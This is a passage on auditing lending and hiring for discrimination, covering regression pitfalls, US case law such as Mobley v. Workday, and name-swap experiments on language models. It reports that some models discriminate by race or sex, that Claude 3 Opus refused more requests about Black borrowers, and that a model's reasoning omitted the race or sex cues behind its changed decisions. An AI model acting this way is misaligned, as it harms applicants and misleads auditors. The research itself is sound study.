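An auditor who leaves out postcode gets a δ of −0.15, a gap of 15 percentage points. Controlling for postcode brings δ to zero, because the lender approved both groups at the same rate within each district. Living in the North raised an applicant's chance of approval by 30 points, and white applicants were 50 points more likely to live there. Postcode therefore accounts for the whole gap (0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15).

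Whether the second regression clears the lender depends on why the lender prefers the North. Houses in the South may flood, so that the lender loses more when a borrower there defaults. Or a manager may have marked the South down because Black people live there, which is redlining. The approval files would be identical in both cases.

### Too few controls and too many

Omitted-variable bias arises when an auditor leaves out something that affected the decisions and differs between the groups. Its size follows the same arithmetic:

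gap without the variable = gap with it + (its effect on approval × the group difference in it)

Unrecorded savings can distort the estimate for race as well as the one for postcode. If white applicants have more savings on average, the regression will show a racial gap even if loan officers treat applicants with equal savings the same. A missing feature can also hide discrimination if it favours the group that the lender treats worse.

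Controlling for every available feature can hide discrimination. If a firm hires clerks by height, it will hire few women, yet a regression that controls for height will find no difference between men's and women's chances of being hired. Ian Ayres called this included-variable bias. It arises when the auditor controls for a feature that the decision-maker has no good reason to use, or one through which the discrimination itself works.

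Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a way between the two for decisions with a measurable aim. Applied to lending, it has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded features to estimate each applicant's risk of default.
2. Regress approval on race and that estimated risk, with no other controls.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded feature would have to be to overturn the result.

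Postcode now counts only as far as it predicts default. If the invented lender's two districts carry the same risk, the full 15-point gap returns. If the South is risky enough to explain its lower approval rate, the gap stays at zero. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that conventional regressions could mislead.

The method needs a trustworthy record of outcomes, but nobody knows whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid. If the bank accepted only the most promising applicants from the South, its loans there will make the district's applicants look safer than they are as a group.

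Some economists compare default rates among approved borrowers instead of using controls. If a bank holds Black applicants to a stricter standard, those it approves should default less often. This outcome test can also mislead. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose default risk is below 10%. Half its white borrowers have a risk of 1% and half 9%, while all its Black borrowers have a risk of 9%. The default rate will be 5% for white borrowers and 9% for Black borrowers, so the bank will seem to favour Black applicants even though it applied the same standard to everyone. The test should compare only borrowers who barely qualified, because an average over all borrowers also includes the safer ones.

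American lenders must report race for most home loans, but federal rules generally forbid them to ask for it on other consumer loans. Auditors of car loans or credit cards therefore often estimate race from surname and address. If they then control for postcode, they use much the same information twice, once to estimate race and again to explain differences in lending between racial groups.

### What mortgage records show

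Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston made the best-known attempt to fill in missing variables in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996). They asked lenders for details missing from the public data, such as credit history and debts, on applications made in 1990. Lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Controlling for the added details cut the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. If all the controls are legitimate, more than half of the raw gap was omitted-variable bias. Critics argued for years about whether further variables would have removed the rest.

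Newer records leave much less unexplained. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used confidential applications from 2018 and 2019, which include credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that are not given the applicant's race. After they controlled for recorded risk, racial gaps in refusal rates of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and they argue that unrecorded risk explains at least part of these gaps. This is good evidence that loan officers seldom treated similar files differently. It is weaker evidence about disparate impact, because controlling for the software's recommendation means treating every factor the software weighed as legitimate.

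Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoid much of the argument over controls by using the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac price credit risk. These government-backed companies guarantee many American mortgages, taking over the risk of default for a fee set by a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the house price. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must come from something else.

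A 2019 draft found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a house and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, 7.9 basis points come to about $200 a year. The published version estimates a total cost of over $450 million a year, down from $765 million in the draft. The draft also found that online lenders discriminated 40% less than others, but in the published version their gap on these guaranteed loans is similar to other lenders'. An online application hides the borrower's face, so face-to-face prejudice is an unlikely cause. The draft suggests that lenders charge more to people who shop around less or who live where there is little competition. Those prices would depend on correlated features that have nothing to do with repayment.

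Interest is only part of the price, however, because borrowers can pay "points" up front in exchange for a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Bhutta and Hizmo found gaps in interest rates between minority and white borrowers on government-insued loans, but differences in points offset them, and lenders offered both groups the same menu of rates and points. These loans came from a different programme, so the result does not overturn Bartlett and colleagues' finding, but it shows that an audit can find a gap because its data lack one variable.

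In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on millions of American mortgages with a conventional statistical model and a more flexible machine-learning one. Neither used race. The flexible model was more accurate, and it lowered the estimated risk of about 65% of white and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic ones. A minimal pair would not detect this shift, because changing only the applicant's race would not affect either model's prediction. The researchers attribute most of the shift to the flexible model's better fit of the relation between ordinary features and default, rather than to its inferring race from those features. Their simulations use only loans that lenders had already approved, so they leave out the people a new model might newly admit.

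### The but-for question

Under American law, what this evidence must show depends on the complaint. Title VII forbids an employer to fire or refuse to hire someone "because of" race or sex, and in *Bostock*, the case of the man fired for being gay, the Supreme Court read those words as a but-for test. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", much as an auditor does with a minimal pair.

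An outcome can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, both mistakes may have been necessary for the collision. Under *Bostock*, an employer can therefore be liable if sex was one but-for cause of its decision, even if other factors also contributed.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found this discriminatory because many women would not outlive the men who paid less. Under that reasoning, an accurate prediction can still be disparate treatment if the employer bases it on sex.

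Plaintiffs rarely have a perfect comparison. A typical claim relies on a similarly placed colleague from another group who fared better, on remarks that suggest bias, or on an employer's changing explanation for its decision. Plaintiffs use regressions when the claim covers a whole workforce. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a pay case, the Supreme Court held that a regression need not include every measurable variable to count as evidence. Omitting an important variable normally makes the regression less persuasive but still admissible.

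Title VII also has a weaker standard than but-for causation. Since 1991 an employee can win by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway, although the employer can then avoid damages. An auditor who reports only flip rates can miss such violations. If hiring software takes two points off for a woman's name, changing the name won't flip the decision for a woman ten points above the cut-off, even though her sex lowered her score.

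### Group rates, necessity and alternatives

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a power company's requirement that workers have a high-school diploma and passing test scores to get its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that either measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company had good intentions. Congress wrote this theory, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991.

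In a disparate impact case, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes a substantial difference between groups. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Neither side has to show what would have happened to a particular worker if that worker had been of another race.

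The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) supplied a rule of thumb for the opening stage, called the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The rule is for jobs, but applied to the invented lender's approval rates it gives 59/74, or 0.797, and two more approvals for Black applicants would have raised the ratio to 80%. Courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. A 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance with a thousand people in each group, but it easily could be with ten.

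Business necessity requires different evidence, usually a validation study that compares scores with later job performance. The invented lender would need figures on losses in the South. Even good figures might not be enough, because requiring insurance for houses that flood could protect the bank just as well as penalizing the whole district, and shut out fewer Black applicants. The insurance requirement would then be a less discriminatory alternative. Many models can predict default almost equally well while approving different people, so looking for alternatives means testing more than one.

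### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, makes employers who use certain automated hiring tools commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The audit compares groups of applicants and involves no minimal pairs. For a tool that selects people, the formula is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

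For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not cover age or disability.

If software advances 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%), the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 22/30, or 0.73. That would fail the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the figure and keep using the tool.

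An impact ratio and a minimal pair can each miss what the other finds. If software takes five points off every résumé with a woman's name, but the women who apply to this firm have qualifications worth five points more on average, men's and women's scores could match, for a ratio of 1.00. Swapping the names would still expose the penalty. Software that ignores names and rewards unbroken employment would pass the name swap but could still have a ratio of 0.73.

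Compliance with the law has been poor or, at best, impossible to verify. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may have been exempt, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that has ignored the rules. Employers with bad ratios also have a motive to conclude that they are exempt, since a plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.5 against them.

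The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, where the comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter little if the city seldom finds a violation.

### Mobley v. Workday

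The leading American case on hiring software concerns disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Every employer turned him down, one of them at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023.

In her 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed. Workday had argued that a software vendor is not an employer. Lin held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. She gave Workday's lawyer the hypothetical of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out all applicants from historically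 Black colleges. The employers would not know, so without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Mobley's degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and his résumé gave his graduation year as 1995. Lin found it plausible that software could infer his race and age from such details, as it might from a postcode. But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tool to have unequal effects, and knowing about such effects is not the same as intending them.

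In May 2025, Lin allowed people over forty to join an age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal statute on age discrimination does not protect job applicants.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 decided what the plaintiffs could add, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Claims under California's employment statute go ahead even for people who live elsewhere, since Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff may argue that the software inferred her state of health from proxies such as medical leave. Lin threw out another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not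 asked permission to add them. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs asked in September to represent whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday contends that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that the disputed features ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age, because the data do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

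Workday argues that if its software were causing the harm, the plaintiffs would describe different results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. They describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. But most job applications are unsuccessful anyway. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness for 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. Statements from people who joined a lawsuit cannot show whether a feature changed that rate for one group. Selection rates by group, before and after each employer switched the feature on, would be much better evidence.

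### The retreat from disparate impact in Washington

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact, the theory Mobley relies on. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The 2026 Justice Department opinion goes further by calling the theory unconstitutional, but it does not bind the courts, and the 1991 text of Title VII is still in force.

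Credit law gives plaintiffs less support because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike Title VII, does not spell out disparate impact. For decades they relied on the "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Act. The test's wording dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell notes that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

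Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association sued on 29 October to overturn the changes, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

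Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 2015. Some states have their own disparate impact rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection has some force against a fix like the one for the toy lender, which added 15 points for every member of one group, but much less against dropping a postcode penalty that predicts nothing.

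### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone complains about them. It classes AI as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for software that detects financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and lenders must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it to score people.

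The Act prescribes neither an impact ratio nor a counterfactual test, so a developer can choose its measure, and a regulator can ask it to explain the choice. In exceptional cases, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Without that permission, many European firms could not calculate group rates. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems.

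### What a clean audit is worth to a defendant

A clean counterfactual audit is most useful to a company accused of disparate treatment by software. The company can take the plaintiff's application, change the protected attribute, run it through the same version of the software with the same settings, and show that the score does not change. Few employers who rely on human judgment could give a court such direct evidence.

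For Mobley, though, changing the name would prove very little, because Morehouse would still be on the résumé, and an auditor would find it as hard to replace as Howard University. Age is even harder to change. Moving his graduation from 1995 to 2020 would leave a young man with decades of work history, and cutting that history would remove experience that employers may lawfully value. A clean result for one employer also may not hold for the next, since, according to Workday, its three disputed features came from two different companies and each customer configures them.

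Mobley's remaining federal claims, however, allege disparate impact. Workday told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if every minimal pair confirmed this, the plaintiffs could still argue that those qualifications exclude older or Black applicants at a higher rate. Workday would then need group rates that show no such disparity, or proof that the scores predict job performance.

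An audit may still help show that an employer took care. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to claims under the state's employment statute, and the Workday case now includes such claims. The quality, scope and recency of the testing matter, as do its results and the company's response to them. An employer that commissioned a name-swap test but never calculated selection rates would have evidence of only narrow testing. An employer that kept using the software after a test found a problem might be in a worse position in court than if it had never run the test.

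## Name-swap experiments on language models

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do with employers. Requests are also cheap, and Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications.

### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with a real or invented base application. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four candidates for each, with schools and past employers suited to the job's location and industry. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) creates mortgage applicants by randomly combining credit scores, incomes, loan amounts, counties and a few other entries.

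In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the real files of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their video interviews. Real files can contain details that contradict a new name, so the researchers removed mentions of husbands, wives and ethnic background, and gave every applicant a degree from one of three similar, racially mixed Texas universities. This avoids the difficulty with Howard University, but it also means the study didn't test how a model treats a Howard graduate.

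Next, the auditor chooses names. Gao and colleagues reused the lists from the field experiments on employers. Gaebler and colleagues drew theirs from North Carolina's voter register, picking the twenty full names that most strongly suggested each combination of race and sex. They then prompted the models to classify each fictitious applicant by race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. This check is worth copying because a model that doesn't connect a name with a race will pass the audit even if it would discriminate against applicants whose race it could identify.

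The instruction gives the model a role and an answer format. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager and had to answer only "yes" or "no". Other auditors ask for a rating, a salary or an interest rate, which can reveal a penalty too small to change a yes to a no. Some ask the model to choose between two candidates, which is riskier because the format itself can create a gap between groups. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forced choices between résumés produced a selection rate for one group only 0.39 times the other's, and attributes the gap to the answer format and the order of the candidates rather than to bias.

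The last choice is how to sample the answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which the model gives its most probable word, so they got one answer per application. This hides some effects and magnifies others. A name change that lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60% leaves the answer unchanged, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% flips it. Auditors can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly, but many companies that sell access to models do not reveal them.

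### McNemar's test

In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer, so these pairs don't show the direction of a gap. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the answers differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which the white-named applicant gets a yes and the Black-named one a no, and c the number that go the other way. If names made no difference on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and b and c would be about equal.

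GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave Gao and colleagues 1,396 discordant pairs. A fair coin tossed that many times would nearly always land heads between 661 and 735 times. The actual split was 953 to 443 in favour of white names. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and a value near 186 almost never. The gap itself is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

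GPT-3.5-turbo's flip rate is 1,396 / 24,024, or 5.8%. The flip rate is easy to confuse with the gap, but the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-120b changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the flips split 1,382 to 1,421, which gives a χ² of about 0.5 and no detectable gap. McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions, so it cannot distinguish a model that ignores names from one that flips equally often in each direction.

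The four pairs for each advertisement share an employer and a job title, so they are not independent. Gao and colleagues therefore redrew whole advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which hardly changed their conclusions.

### The first experiments

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) introduced a set of test questions called DiscrimEval and used it to test the company's own Claude 2. They had a language model write questions about 70 decisions, from approving a mortgage to granting parole to going on a date, each worded so that "yes" was good for the person. They then varied the person's age, race and gender, either stating all three or giving the age and a name.

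Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability that Claude 2 would answer "yes" and compared its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), with those for a white man of 60. A difference of +1 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. When the question stated race and gender, the model favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and it disfavoured people over 60. When only a name conveyed race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

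Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked eight models to rate each of their teaching applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and most of them rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

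Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a different kind of model, the retrieval model, and got a very different result. A retrieval model turns each document into a list of numbers, and software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 résumés, ranked them with three such models, and looked at which résumés reached the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared them.

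But the white names were about five and a half times as common in written text as the Black ones, roughly the ratio of the two populations in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were no more common than the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in only 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to what real applicants would face, since white applicants tend to have more common names. However, it is poor evidence that the models were responding to race, because changing how common the names were reversed the result.

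### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran the first large test on lending. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from federal records, gave each a credit score of 640, 715 or 790, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. When the application stated the borrower's race, the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with identical finances, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was widest for borrowers with poor credit.

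They then removed the stated race and used names that more than 80% of survey respondents had recognised as Black or white. The approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points, both still statistically significant. A test that states the applicant's race can therefore overstate the gap that a lender's software would produce with ordinary files, which contain names but no entry for race. It can also understate the gap if training has reduced the model's bias specifically when the word "Black" appears.

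Bowen and colleagues also gave the version with stated race to seven other models available in April 2024. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers, but the approval results were less consistent. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so a test of approvals alone would have missed the disparity in their interest rates. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white borrower but only 74% of those about a Black one, often explaining that it was uncomfortable making a recommendation when race was included. Auditors usually drop unanswered requests before comparing decisions, which in this case would have hidden a difference in treatment.

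Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest gap by about 60%. Tamkin and colleagues likewise found that telling Claude 2 discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences in its answers. By 2024, it was reasonable to think that an employer or lender could fix much of the problem by adding one line to a prompt.

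### Adding realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that the one-line fix was fragile. They put names on real information technology résumés and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With an otherwise bare prompt, the four openly available models they tested showed gaps below about 2 percentage points.

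Then they added details an employer might include in the prompt, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

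Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from the Meta careers page text, the most obvious possible cause of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of these results was predictable, so a single audit is unlikely to show how a model will behave once customers write their own prompts.

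The written reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and found that the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Their remedy also offers some evidence about why the names mattered. A model processes each word through layers of numerical activity. Karvonen and Marks used the DiscrimEval questions to find the direction in which this activity differs between Black and white people, and between women and men. When they shifted the activity to the midpoint as the model read the résumés, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case. A correction learned from different texts should not have worked so well if the models had been reacting only to odd spellings of particular names. The direction could still include ideas about class that the model associates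 with race, so the result doesn't settle what names convey.

### Fourteen models compared

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models from eight developers, and their results were mostly the opposite of those from most field experiments on employers. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Two more leaned the same way, but with fourteen models tested, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

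The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with results, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. Most of the differences were under 1 point, but Claude 3 Haiku advanced women 5.80 points more often than men.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations, and suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. The evidence for the later half of the pattern comes from thirteen models and is fairly solid. The evidence for a reversal comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one 2023 model they tested. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured women and non-white people, and Gaebler and colleagues found the same of GPT-3.5 when it rated teachers. Gao and colleagues' results therefore show at most that one early model leaned towards white names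 on one task.

GPT-3.5-turbo was also unusual in advancing 91% of applicants, while the later models advanced between 13% and 78%. The test therefore showed whom it rejected only when it was rejecting few applicants. As with human employers, a gap at one level of selectivity is a weak guide to the gap at another.

The one-word answers are another limit. Gao and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning that newer OpenAI models normally do before replying, which made the models easier to compare but less like those employers use. Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning could remove a gap of several points and that a stricter instruction could restore it, so Gao and colleagues' results might be better or worse with reasoning switched on.

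### Newer tests of pay and lending

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés and asked five models what salary the applicant should earn. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

However, the versions also differed in title (such as Mr. or Ms.), pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, which the researchers wrote so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, they took 300 of the résumés and gave some men's names the women's descriptions and some women's names the men's. The descriptions changed the salary estimate in every case they tested. With the descriptions held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to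 act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert with fairness training. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the newest lending test, changes the neighbourhood instead of the name. It pairs each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents with a second version that places the same borrower in a mostly white area with a similar average income in the same city. The prompt gives the share of minority residents as a number.

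Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 12 percentage points and reached 20.6 for Hispanic areas in New York, where the model denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the relocated ones. These gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice, because the prompts contained no credit score, which left the models little other information to use, and every application was one that a real lender had refused.

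The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate, so a test that recorded only approvals and denials would have found almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues also asked for the reasons for denial, which American lenders must give to rejected applicants. Among Hispanic applications in New York that Mistral-7B denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. A borrower given "other" instead of a specific reason, such as too much debt, doesn't know what to fix.

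Instructions against bias worked much less well in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment than in Bowen and colleagues'. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved its gap, from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen2.5-7B of the law raised its gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the message format these models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

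Both of these studies appeared in November 2026 but used small or old models. The newest model that Gao and colleagues tested, GLM-5.1, came out in April 2026, so none of the three studies covers a model released in the second half of the year. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), which compares ten existing tests on ten leading models, suggests that newer models have learned to pass the best-known tests. On two tests that ask directly about stereotypes, most of the models nearly always gave the neutral answer, but the other eight tests all detected gender bias about occupations.

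### Conflicting directions

Here are the main results together.

| Study | Model | Cue | Task | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2 | Name | 70 kinds of decision | Probability of "yes" | Favoured women and most non-white groups |
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Name, title, pronouns | Teaching jobs | Rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women and minority applicants |
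| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Name | Entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Name | Entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favoured Black names by 0.6 points and women by 1.9 |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Name, title, pronouns, descriptions | Assessing résumés | Salary | Favoured men by $899 a year |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Name | Entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favoured Black names by 3.0 points |
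| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Neighbourhood | Mortgages | Approve or deny | Denied minority areas 12 points more often |
| Karvonen and Marks | Mistral Small 24B | Name | IT jobs, with Meta's details | Yes or no | Favoured Black names by 11 points |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three retrieval models | First name | Matching résumés to jobs | Top 10% | Favoured white names, or Black names when equally common |
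| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | Mortgages | Approval and interest rate | Approved Black names 1.3 points less often, at rates 0.10 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Name | Entry-level jobs | Yes or no | No detectable gap |

The rows that share a model show that the direction of bias can change with the task. Llama-3.1-8B was the model most favourable to Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but it disfavoured minority areas the most in Agarwal and colleagues' lending test. GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men but suggested paying them less. Describing a model as biased for or against a group therefore makes little sense without naming the task.

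The cause of the conflict is harder to identify. Models favour Black applicants in most hiring tests and disfavour them in most lending tests, perhaps because developers have trained them more on the famous résumé experiment than on mortgages. But the studies also differ in their cues, instructions and answer formats, any of which could be responsible. Some audits find no effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises work by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage and found that none of their 36 planned comparisons held up after correction for multiple testing.

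Gao and colleagues' experiment is the strongest of these on the narrow question of whether a model responded to a list of names. It used a great many pairs, identical apart from the name, and gave every model the same ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from 0.21 points in favour of white names to 0.48 points in favour of Black names. This is good evidence that this model, with this prompt, had no average gap as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. The experiment is equally good evidence that the names changed some decisions by the seven models that clearly favoured Black names.

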